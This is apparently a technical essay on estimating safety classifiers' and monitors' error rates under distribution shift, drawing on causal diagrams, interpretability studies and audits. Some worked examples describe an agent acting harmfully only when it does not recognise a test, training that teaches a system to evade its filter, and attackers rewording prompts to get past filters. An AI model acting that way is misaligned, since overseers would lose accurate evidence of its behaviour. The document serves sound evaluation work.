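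An LLM labeller may also miss some of the same harmful items as the filter. If the LLM correctly labels only half of the harmful items that the filter passed, it would find 3 in a sample of 300 passed items instead of 6, and the estimated FNR would fall from 18.4% to 10.1%. Human checks on a random tenth of that sample would probably miss the problem, because 30 passed items have a better than even chance of including no harmful ones.

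## Why is causal structure hard to specify for learned systems?

Every adjustment in the preceding sections started from an existing causal diagram. In medicine, the nodes are usually recorded quantities such as age and blood pressure, whose causes and effects doctors have studied for decades. A safety classifier reads tokens or activations, much of which a learned system produces. The analyst has to decide what the variables are, which way the arrows run and which mechanisms may have changed, and several answers often fit the data equally well. Her advantage over the doctor is that she can rerun the system under altered conditions.

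### Variables that nobody has defined

Few texts in the target distribution have a close match in the source distribution, so the analyst has to break text into variables such as topic, tone, length or attack style. The data gives no reason to prefer one set of variables over another. Activations are even harder to break into variables, because the individual numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

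Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for human-readable algorithms inside neural networks, have found that many explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every circuit, meaning every part that might compute XOR by itself, and they found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each of these circuits allowed 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five.

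Two explanations of a network can both fit what it does now but imply different results if part of it changes. Suppose a classifier flags items that have exactly one of two features, A and B. One description is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". If the first is right, an update that disables the check for "both" will cause false alarms on items with both features. If the second is right, an update that disables the check for "A without B" will make the classifier miss items that have only A. Both descriptions fit the classifier's verdicts from before the update, so those verdicts don't show which is correct.

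*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a stricter test called causal abstraction, which counts a network as implementing an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm under the matching intervention. They use an alignment map to specify which part of the state corresponds to which variable of the algorithm.

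Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map from a network's internal states to an algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's internal states preserve all information about the input. In experiments, a match was possible even for networks that couldn't perform the task, which was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With flexible maps, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights 100% of the time.

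Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids this problem. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training. But restricting them this way means assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always do so.

Méloux and colleagues mention a more pragmatic reply, that an explanation may only need to predict and control behaviour. This reply works fairly well for error rates. If nobody changes the classifier, its verdict depends only on its input, so its inner workings don't matter. The analyst also doesn't need the one true set of variables, because any set that blocks every path from the selection node will give the correct FNR. However, she can't determine from the source data whether a given set blocks every path.

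### Whether harm is a cause or an effect

An analyst may need different estimators for the same classifier, depending on whether "harmful" refers to an annotator's label, which is an effect of the text, or to the writer's intent, which is a cause of it.

Suppose 80% of malicious writers' prompts are blunt and 20% are ambiguous. Other users' prompts are 5% blunt, 15% ambiguous and 80% innocuous. A filter flags the blunt prompts and passes the rest. Under the written policy, annotators label all the blunt prompts and a fifth of the ambiguous ones harmful. In the target distribution, the share of malicious writers rises from 10% to 40%.

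| Per 1,000 prompts | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From malicious writers | 100 | 400 |
| Blunt | 125 | 350 |
| Ambiguous | 155 | 170 |
| Innocuous | 720 | 480 |
| FNR if "harmful" means against the policy | 19.9% | 8.9% |
| FNR if "harmful" means malicious intent | 20% | 20% |

Standardising by type of prompt gives the correct 8.9% for the policy label, but for the intent label the source FNR carries over unchanged. An analyst who standardised the intent labels by type of prompt would also get 8.9%, less than half the true figure, and could not detect the mistake from the texts or the verdicts.

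Whether a label is a cause or an effect matters for monitors that look for deception by an AI system. If reviewers call a statement deceptive whenever it contradicts the system's logs, the label is an effect of the statement and the logs. If they call it deceptive only when the system meant to mislead, the label represents a hidden cause of the statement. Researchers can create examples with a known cause by instructing a system to lie, but an instructed lie may look different from an uninstructed one.

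The direction of causation can be unclear even for well-studied diseases. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) sorted the 25 features in a diabetes dataset by their relation to the disease. They were confident that four were causes, including education and past smoking, and that six were effects, including high blood pressure. Many of the others could be either. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can lead to weight gain.

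For content filters, a team can make the label an effect of the text by defining harm as a violation of a written policy that annotators apply to the text. This works less well for deception or malicious intent, because the operator wants to detect the hidden cause of the text. The choice of label also limits what carries over to a new population. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that when the selection node points at the label, no set of features predicts the label equally well in every population. If the share of malicious writers changes, an analyst therefore can't correct the estimated probability of malicious intent by choosing better text features.

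### Model updates

When a developer updates an AI system, the same prompt can produce different activations and a different answer. In a selection diagram, the update affects at least two mechanisms:

```
               [S]          [S]
                │            │
                ▼            ▼
prompt ──► activations ──► answer ──► harm label
                │
                └──► probe's verdict
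```

Users may also send different prompts to a more capable system, and the policy team may revise its rules for the launch. If both happen, selection nodes point to the prompt and the label as well, and none of the earlier error rates applies to the new system.

*When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that a change in a single hidden variable that influences both inputs and labels can cause covariate shift, label shift and a change in the harm rule at once. The joint distribution of inputs and labels stays the same at each value of the hidden variable, so an analyst who could record that variable could adjust for it. After a model update, the relevant variable is the version number, which is known, but the source data contain no items from the new version, so overlap fails completely.

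An update can make a system comply with fewer harmful requests while raising its answer filter's false negative rate (FNR). Suppose the old version complied with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, 90 times in ordinary prose and 10 times in a terse style. The filter missed 9 of the prose answers and 5 of the terse ones, for an FNR of 14%. The new version complies with only 60 of the same requests, but 40 of those answers are terse. If the filter still misses 10% of prose answers and 50% of terse ones, it now misses 22 of the 60. Its FNR rises to 36.7%, and more harmful answers get through than before.

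In this example, the analyst can adjust for style. But with a probe, the miss rate within each style may also change, because the activations no longer have the same meaning. Fomin found that systems can differ greatly even when each has its own probe.

If an update alters only a few mechanisms, the analyst can leave those out. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this with a method they call graph surgery. In their lung cancer example, where prescribing habits differ between hospitals, the predictor uses

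$$P(\text{cancer})\;P(\text{chest pain}\mid \text{cancer},\ \text{aspirin}),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Neither factor depends on who gets aspirin. The predictor still makes use of a patient's aspirin record, since aspirin relieves chest pain, but ignores the prescribing habits behind it. The method requires knowledge of which mechanisms changed, and it has little to work with if nearly all of them did.

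A developer can at least separate changes in the model from changes in its users by running the same prompts through both versions. Only the new answers then need labels. A filter that takes only the prompt as input will give the same outputs for both versions, so its error rates won't change unless the prompts or the meaning of "harmful" change.

### Inputs that respond to the classifier

Users who know that a classifier filters their text may change what they write. The text then depends on the classifier, and the target distribution doesn't exist until the operator turns the classifier on.

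Suppose a new filter catches 90 of 100 harmful prompts in a test on old traffic. After launch, 45 of the 90 blocked writers give up. The other 45 rewrite their prompts, and 15 of the rewritten prompts get through. The 10 writers whom the filter missed carry on as before. The filter now misses 25 of 55 harmful prompts, or 45%, compared with 10% in the test.

Research on strategic classification studies this kind of response. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Applicants who raise their income become more likely to repay, which is a real improvement. If education merely correlates with repayment, applicants who obtain another qualification raise their predicted chance of repaying without becoming more likely to repay, which is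 gaming.

Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier based only on causes can be free of errors after applicants adapt, as long as hidden factors affect the outcome only within a limited range and applicants are willing to make enough effort. For example, suppose applicants with an income of at least 60 always repay a loan, those below 40 never do, and hidden factors decide the outcome in between. A bank approves everyone with an income of at least 60. If each applicant can raise their income by 20, everyone who starts between 40 and 60 will reach 60 and repay, and the bank will correctly reject those who start below 40. If they can raise it by only 10, the bank will reject everyone who starts below 50, including some who would have repaid.

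The same reasoning could apply to well-meaning users when a filter blocks their borderline prompts. If the filter responds only to what makes a request harmful, any change that gets the request through also makes it harmless. The reasoning is less reassuring about attackers, because they gain nothing from getting a harmless request through, whereas applicants in the bank example benefit from approval itself. Góis and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, not on safety classifiers.

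Training can create the same dependence without any users. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a filter has an FNR and FPR of 10%. The filter passes 10 harmful and 810 harmless outputs. If training rewards passing until the system produces only outputs of the kinds that passed, in the same proportions, the harmful share drops from 10% to 1.2%. But the filter's FNR on the new outputs is 100%, because all the harmful ones are of kinds it misses. An operator who assumed the FNR was still 10% would see no flags and conclude the harm had disappeared. A second classifier that isn't used in training would give a better estimate, provided it doesn't miss the same outputs.

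### Tests that the system recognises

Error rates measured in a test apply to real use only if the AI system behaves the same way in both. A system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently. Recognising the test doesn't affect the estimate unless it changes the system's behaviour. If it does, a selection node in the causal diagram has to point at that behaviour, even when the prompts and the classifier are identical.

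Suppose an AI agent works through 1,000 test tasks while a monitor watches for harmful actions. The agent recognises 600 of the tasks as tests and does nothing harmful in them. It acts harmfully in 20 of the other 400, and the monitor catches 18 of these. The base rate of harmful action in the test is 2%. If the agent never mistakes a real task for a test, and the tasks are otherwise similar, the base rate in real use will be 5%.

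The monitor's estimated false negative rate (FNR) is 10%, and this estimate also applies in real use if the harmful actions there look the same as in the test. But it is based on only 20 harmful actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 30%. If the agent had recognised every task, the test would have contained no harmful actions, and we could not have estimated the FNR from it.

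In principle, the analyst can adjust for recognition as she would for language. She needs to know which tasks the agent recognised, and she needs enough unrecognised tasks in the source data. An imperfect measure of recognition would remove only part of the error, as the imperfect language detector did.

Signs of a test can mislead the classifier too. Developers often train on artificial attacks and real harmless traffic, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probes. In such data, anything that marks a prompt as artificial also predicts harm. Suppose a probe learns to add two points for harmful content and one point for signs of a test, and flags anything that scores three. It catches every attack in the test but misses every attack in real use, because the signs are absent there. Adding artificial harmless prompts to the training data would weaken the false association between artificiality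 and harm. Recorded real tasks make better test material because they contain fewer signs of a test.

### Do causal features predict better in new domains?

Adjustment relies on experts to say which relations stay the same. Nastl and Hardt tested a closely related idea, that a model trained only on the causes of an outcome will remain more accurate in a new population. They compared sets of features on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

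Models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only causes on every task, in both the original population and the new one. Their accuracy also fell no more in the new population than that of the models that used only causes. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population. Special methods for learning stable relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

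*When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, presents the research on hidden variables described above and reports similar results with Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The table shows accuracy in new populations. "Arguably causal" features include those that could be either causes or effects. Boosted trees and the neural network are ordinary methods, and the other three aim to make models robust to shifts.

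| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method did worst with only the causal features. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to the information other features carry about hidden variables that influence both inputs and outcome. Including those features makes the relation between features and outcome more stable. A moderation team might see this if an unrecorded spam campaign changed both the texts and the share of harmful ones, and posting times helped reveal the campaign. The verified accounts in an earlier section had the opposite effect, so the analyst still has to consider why a feature is informative.

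Nastl and Hardt state that their results are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a model using all the causes has the lowest worst-case error when the features can change arbitrarily but the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed. But real shifts are often milder, and datasets often lack important causes. In their hospital mortality task, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as clearly causal, which leaves a causal model with very little information.

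In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that several features classified as causal had some of the least stable relations with the outcome, including place of birth and race in the income task. Either the classification was wrong or hidden variables interfered. Many non-causal features were stable, so leaving them out only discarded information.

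They also simulated data in which the causal model wins. The outcome was

$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ stands for the non-causal ones, and $s$ changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. Suppose that $r$ is a single feature, independent of $x$, that $b=1$, and that $r$ and the noise both have a variance of 1. A model that uses only $x$ then has a mean squared error of 2 in both cases. A model that uses both features has an error of 1 if the relation stays the same and 5 if it reverses. Read literally, the equation makes $r$ a cause of $y$ too, so the simulation mainly shows the cost of relying on a relation that reverses.

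Such reversals may be rare in the usual test data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks contain no shifts in which misleading correlations do harm, so these benchmarks can't show the benefit of avoiding such correlations. Averages can also hide failures, as Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Suppose that 5% of target items are a new kind of attack. If a revised classifier improves from 90% to 94% accuracy on ordinary items but drops from 80% to 40% on the attacks, its overall accuracy still rises from 89.5% to 91.3%.

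Some results favour using causal knowledge. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to guide feature construction, without excluding everything else. In the developers' own tests on US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when applied to another state or a later year. In two of the three tests, a rival method based on correlations did worse than a model using the raw features.

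Causal knowledge may be most useful when combined with a few target labels. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of an analyst who has several candidate sets of stable features and doesn't know which is best. She trains one model on each set using plentiful source data, then uses the target labels to choose between the models or combine them. If one candidate is clearly best, she needs on the order of $d$ target labels instead of $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the error she will tolerate beyond the best possible model's. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.01, that is on the order of 20 labels instead of 2,000.

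If the candidates have similar errors, the advantage disappears. Distinguishing two models whose errors differ by $\Delta$ takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ labels, and Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 100 labels, while simple cross-validation may need roughly 10,000. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the target differs greatly from the source. The theory covers only linear regression.

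These studies all train new models, but their results still suggest caution about experts' lists of stable relations, because the classifications that Machlanski and colleagues criticise came from a careful review of published research.

### Experiments that doctors cannot run

An analyst can test some of the arrows in her causal diagram directly, because an AI system can process the same prompt twice from the same starting state with only one thing changed. Doctors have to compare different patients, since a patient who takes a drug can't also go without it.

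Suppose a filter misses long attacks more often than short ones. The length may be responsible, or people who write long attacks may also word them in ways the filter misses. To find out, an analyst can add the same harmless document to each of 200 short attacks. If the filter missed 10 of them before and misses 60 now, the added text caused the difference, because nothing else changed. If the filter's answers vary at random, the analyst can run each version many times and compare the miss rates.

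| Arrow | Experiment | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| From length to verdict | Add harmless text to the same prompts | How attackers write long prompts |
| From signs of a test to behaviour | Run the same task with and without them | The effect of signs that nobody thought to vary |
| From model version to answer | Run the same prompts through both versions | How users respond to the new version |
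| From wording to harm label | Have annotators label edited copies | Whether the policy will change |
| From internal state to answer | Replace part of the state and run the rest | Whether that part means what the analyst thinks |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. If replacing part of the state changes the answer, that part has an effect, but it may not represent what the analyst says it does, such as "intent". Méloux and colleagues describe a related dispute over whether such replacements can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the network works.

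The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest a useful control: repeating the search on a network with random weights. If the supposed variable is just as easy to find there, finding it in the trained network is weak evidence. Testing on new inputs also helps, because their theorem shows only that a matching map exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

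These experiments can test arrows within the AI system and its classifier, but most selection nodes point at variables that depend on people's behavior. An analyst can measure how a filter responds to any prompt she has, but she can't learn from rerunning old prompts which prompts the target's users will write or what they will intend by them. If attackers have started to write long prompts in a new way, the 60 misses in the experiment may be far from the true number in the target, and only data from the target can correct the estimate.

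## How can the assumptions be checked, and how wrong can the estimate be?

Unlabelled target data can show whether the inputs have changed, but an analyst needs target labels to tell whether similar inputs are still equally likely to be harmful or misclassified. A transport audit, a small labelled sample from the target, can catch a large failure with a few hundred labels if harm is common, but needs thousands if harm is rare. Without target labels, the analyst can calculate how far the error rate would move if an assumption were wrong by a given amount, though the range is often wide.

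### What the data can test

The analyst can check overlap without labels because it concerns only the inputs. She trains a model to tell source items from target items, as she would to estimate weights, and looks for target items that the model classifies as target with near certainty, since these have no close match in the source. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* warns that this check is difficult with many covariates. Grouping items coarsely makes the check easier to pass but less informative, as the earlier Swahili example shows.

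*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) tests where selection nodes belong in a causal diagram. For each variable, the test reweights the data so that the variable's direct causes have the same distribution in source and target. If the variable's average still differs between the two, its own mechanism has probably changed, and the variable needs a selection node.

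The tests were applied to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on American patients and 12.86 points on Colombian ones. The tests showed that the Colombian patients were older, that 3 of 27 conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and that the images differed even after adjusting for age, sex and condition. Because all three had changed, neither covariate shift nor label shift described the data.

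If annotators judge harm from the text, the analyst can test whether the texts have changed without target labels, but needs them to test whether the labelling rule has changed. If the label is the writer's intent, the analyst needs labels to test whether the way attackers write has changed, because the test compares texts with the same intent.

A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. If the share of harmful items in a group rises from 20% to 30%, a test comparing 50 labelled source items with 50 labelled target items would detect the change only about a fifth of the time. Schrouff and colleagues therefore present their tests as a way to find problems, and caution against using them to establish that a mechanism is stable.

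### Explaining a change in the error rate

Once some target labels exist, the analyst can ask why the error rate changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE, which compares source and target on the kinds of items that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the source and target densities, the shared distribution is proportional to

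$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

In the language example, the classifier missed 5% of harmful English items and 30% of those in other languages, and adjusting for language gave a target FNR of 23.75%. Suppose an audit finds that the classifier misses 40% of harmful target items in other languages. The table applies DISDE to the harmful items, using language as the only feature.

| | Share in other languages | FNR in other languages | Overall FNR |
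|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 33% | 30% | 13.3% |
| Shared mix, source error rates | 56% | 30% | 19.0% |
| Shared mix, target error rates | 56% | 40% | 24.6% |
| Target | 75% | 40% | 31.25% |

The FNR rises by 17.9 points. The middle step accounts for 5.6 points, which come from the higher miss rate within other languages, and the other 12.3 points come from the changed mix. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the whole mix were changed first, 10.4 points would come from the mix and 7.5 from the miss rate.

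The split can still suggest a remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out people's education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the recorded features and employment, which suggested that a variable was missing. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

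*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a set of tests for large losses of accuracy within single groups. The user sets the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter. SHIFT searches half of the data for a group that meets both thresholds, then uses the other half to test whether the loss is real. It tests separately for losses caused by changed inputs and by changed outcomes. If either test detects a loss, SHIFT runs further tests to find a few variables that could explain it.

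In one case study, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy at a second hospital, but 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for changed inputs no longer detected a significant loss.

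Singh and colleagues also report that SHIFT detected drops in accuracy on the CivilComments collection of online comments when each comment was represented by 768 numbers. But the tests can miss real problems. In a simulation with 8,000 items from each population, SHIFT detected a change in outcomes within one group only 56% of the time, though the two methods it was compared with did worse, at 26% and 6%.

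| Check | What it tests | Target labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Whether similar source items exist | No |
| Structure test on the text | Whether the texts have changed | Only if the label is a cause of the text |
| Structure test on the harm label | Whether the labelling rule has changed | Yes |
| DISDE | How much each kind of change contributed | Yes |
| SHIFT, changed inputs | Whether some group has more hard items | No |
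| SHIFT, changed outcomes | Whether some group has a new relation between inputs and outcomes | Yes |

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, build a transport audit into the evaluation of language models. They want to know the average quality of the answers that each of several configurations gives, where a configuration is a model with its instructions. A cheap LLM judge scores every answer, and a more expensive source, such as a human expert, labels a small share of them. Their causal diagram is, in simplified form:

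```
                     prompt
                       │
                       ▼
    configuration ──► answer ──► judge's score
                        └──────► expensive label
```

The original also has dashed arrows, which indicate that the relation between score and label may differ between configurations or environments. The diagram shows how this can happen even if the prompts and the judge stay the same. The score only summarizes the answer, so conditioning on it leaves the path from configuration through answer to label open. For example, two configurations may get the same score, one because its answers are good and the other because its answers are long.

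The method first calibrates the judge's scores by fitting a function that converts each score into an expected label, using labelled answers from one base configuration. A higher score never leads to a lower prediction, and the average prediction equals the average label. The function can also account for answer length, because judges often favour long answers. It is an outcome model, $\hat m(X)$, as described earlier, with the score and the length as covariates.

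The second step is to apply the function to another configuration's answers and average the predictions. The error of this average is exactly the mean residual in the target:

$$E_t[Y]-E_t[\hat m(X)] = E_t[Y-\hat m(X)].$$

The third step tests whether the mean residual is zero in each configuration, using new labels from that configuration. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200. If a configuration fails the test, the analyst should recalibrate with labels from it or not report an absolute figure for it.

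The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five configurations:

- a base model, Llama 3.3 70B
- the same model with a different random seed
- the same model with different instructions
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a configuration told to give poor, confusing answers

GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels on a scale from 0 to 1. The results therefore show how well the method predicts a stronger model's labels, which may differ from those of human experts.

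Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023, excluding the deliberately poor configuration. The 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value. After calibration, intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the fitted function contained the true value about 95% of the time.

The calibration passed the mean residual test for three of the four new configurations. It failed for the deliberately poor one, whose mean residual of −0.31 means that its average quality was 0.31 lower than the calibrated judge implied, almost a third of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan state that this error did not affect the configuration's rank, because its corrected value of about 0.48 is well below the others' 0.75. But if 0.48 were the corrected value, the uncorrected value would be about 0.79, which would have ranked it above the others. The 0.48 is therefore probably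 the uncorrected value.

A model that judges its own output can also fail the test. When GPT-4o-mini judged code it had written, the mean residual was −0.065, so its calibrated scores were too high on average.

### Why importance weighting failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new configurations without using their answers. They reweighted the base configuration's answers by how much more or less likely the new configuration was to write each one. The raw weights were nearly useless for three of the four configurations, where the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample size. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 99%, but the method still ranked 47% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

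A high effective sample size shows only that the estimate isn't dominated by a few items. In the language example, weighting every source item at 1 would give an effective sample size of 100% but leave the FNR at the unadjusted 13.3%.

One cause of the failure was a lack of coverage. Landesberg and Narayan define a region that contains the most typical 90% of a new configuration's answers, and measure what share of the base configuration's answers fall inside it. This share was 19% for the larger model, 26% for the deliberately poor configuration and 49% for the changed instructions. They recommend at least 70%. The standard error of a weighted estimate cannot be smaller than

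$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the new configuration's answers in the region (0.9), $\beta$ is the base configuration's share, $n$ is the number of answers and $\sigma$ is the smallest spread of labels for any answer in the region. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two configurations' answers are distributed within the region. With $\beta=0.19$, poor coverage alone makes the standard error at least $2.1\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The mismatch within the region makes it much larger.

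The estimated probabilities were also unreliable. Even for the identical model with a new seed, the raw effective sample size was 26%. Correct weights would all be equal, which would give 100%.

Generating new answers and scoring them with the calibrated judge avoids the need for the weights. A safety team can do this after a model update, but reweighting old prompts to represent new users' prompts has the same coverage problem.

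### When calibration fails and Rogan–Gladen works

Calibration assumes that a given score implies the same expected label in source and target, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator assumes that the judge's FNR and FPR stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan compared the two on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers. When the labelled and unlabelled pairs had the same base rate, calibration was far more accurate, with a typical error of 0.004 compared with 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen. When they changed the base rate in the labelled data from about 50% to 30% or 70%, calibration was off by 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below 0.007. The mean residual test would detect calibration's 0.14 error with a few hundred labels.

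### Why a zero mean residual is not enough

The mean residual test checks an average, so errors in different parts of the data can cancel out. In the first section's example, 180 of 260 flagged items and 20 of 740 passed items were harmful. Suppose the target has the same flag rate, but the classifier passes more of the harmful items.

| | Flagged | Passed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |
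| Harmful (predicted) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmful (actual) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Mean residual | −11.5 points | +4.1 points | 0 |

The base rate is exactly as predicted, so the test passes. But the FNR is 25% instead of 10%, and the FPR is 13.75% instead of 10%. Testing flagged and passed items separately would reveal the change. If the mean residual is zero in both groups, the predicted numbers of misses and false alarms are right, and so are the predicted FNR and FPR. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a similar check that divides the items into ten groups.

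The recommended 50 to 200 labels are also too few if harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 items contains two harmful ones on average, and none 13% of the time.

### What an audit costs

To find 100 harmful items at a base rate of 1%, an auditor has to label about 10,000 random target items, including items the classifier passed. If the classifier misses 24 of the 100, the 95% margin of error for the FNR is about 8 points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels, or 40,000.

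Audits need far fewer labels when harm is common. In the language example, 16% of target items are harmful, so 625 random labels would be enough to find 100 harmful ones. The resulting margin is 8 points, compared with 11 for the reweighted estimate, which used 1,000 source labels. The audit also requires no assumption about the shift.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of items the auditor has to label. The auditor divides the items into groups, labels more items from the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty, and weights each group by its true size. Suppose a second model gives every passed item a risk score, and 100,000 items divide as follows.

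| Group | Items | Harmful | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 760 | 430 |
| Passed, high risk score | 5,000 | 200 | 1,030 |
| Passed, low risk score | 92,000 | 40 | 2,010 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,470 |

About 3,500 labels give the same 8-point margin as 10,000 random ones. Most of the reduction comes from the risk score. Dividing the items only into flagged and passed would still require about 8,700 labels, because misses are very rare among the 97,000 passed items.

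The margin of error is less trustworthy than in a random sample because the auditor will find only about one harmful item among the 2,010 labeled items in the low-risk group. Each harmful item found there represents 46 misses. If the auditor finds none, the estimated FNR is about 21%, but the true rate could be as high as 31%. As in Pinterest's system, a poor risk score would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

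An audit of a single assumption can also be smaller. To check whether the FNR in other languages is still 30%, the auditor can sample only those languages. Detecting a rise to 40% with 80% probability takes about 170 harmful items, or about 860 labels if a fifth of the items are harmful. This assumes the 30% is exact, although it came from only 40 harmful source items.

### How far a wrong assumption moves the FNR

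If an audit is impossible, the analyst can vary the assumption instead. In the language example, three-quarters of the harmful target items are in other languages, so the target FNR is

$$\mathrm{FNR}_t = 0.25\times 5\% + 0.75\times \mathrm{FNR}_{\mathrm{other}}.$$

If the FNR in other languages is 40% instead of 30%, the total rises from 23.75% to 31.25%. If the analyst knows only the share of harmful items in those languages, the FNR in them could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total lies between 1.25% and 76.25%.

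The flag rate can sometimes narrow this range. Suppose the classifier flags only 60 of the 600 target items in other languages, and 120 of the 600 are harmful. It must have passed at least 60 harmful items, so the total FNR is at least 62/160, or 38.75%, even though nobody has labelled any of them.

For data with many covariates, *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* replaces the assumption of a stable relation with a single adjustable number, $\eta$. The odds of harm for every kind of item are $e^\eta$ times as high in the target as in the source:

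$$P_t(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{e^{\eta}\,P_s(Y=1\mid x)}{e^{\eta}\,P_s(Y=1\mid x)+1-P_s(Y=1\mid x)}.$$

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the usual adjusted estimate. The analyst can't determine the true $\eta$ from the data, so she reports results for a range of values. She can choose the range by asking which base rates are plausible in the target.

The original method covers average losses. Applying it separately to misses and to harmful items gives the FNR. In the language example, suppose the FPR is 10% in both groups and the covariates are the language group and the verdict.

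| Odds of harm, compared with the source | Base rate | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 10.7% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Same | 16.0% | 23.75% | 10.0% |
| Double | 22.4% | 31.7% | 6.8% |

An analyst who is confident that between 11% and 22% of target items are harmful would therefore report an FNR of about 18% to 32%. This range covers only changes that multiply the odds by the same factor for every item. In the earlier Swahili example, the true FNR was 38.75% and the base rate was still 16%, but the value of $\eta$ that reproduces this base rate gives an FNR of about 29%. The base rate alone therefore doesn't determine the FNR if the classifier has become worse at recognising some kinds of harm.

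With a binary outcome, the standard version of the method's doubly robust estimator is inconsistent if the outcome model is wrong, even when the weights are correct. The paper gives an alternative version that restores double robustness.

### Worst cases with limits

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes another approach, which is to search for the worst shift of a given size. The user specifies which variables may change in distribution, which must stay fixed, and what proportion of the data to keep. The method then finds the subset of that size with the highest average loss.

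Suppose the analyst has adjusted for language but worries that prompts in other languages will become longer. Of the 40 harmful source items in other languages, 15 are long and the classifier missed 9 of them. The other 25 are short and it missed 3. If neither length becomes more than twice as common among these harmful items, and the classifier still misses the same share of each length, the worst case keeps half the items, all 15 long ones and 5 of the short ones. This gives an FNR of 48% in other languages. If length makes no difference in English, the total FNR is at most 37.25%.

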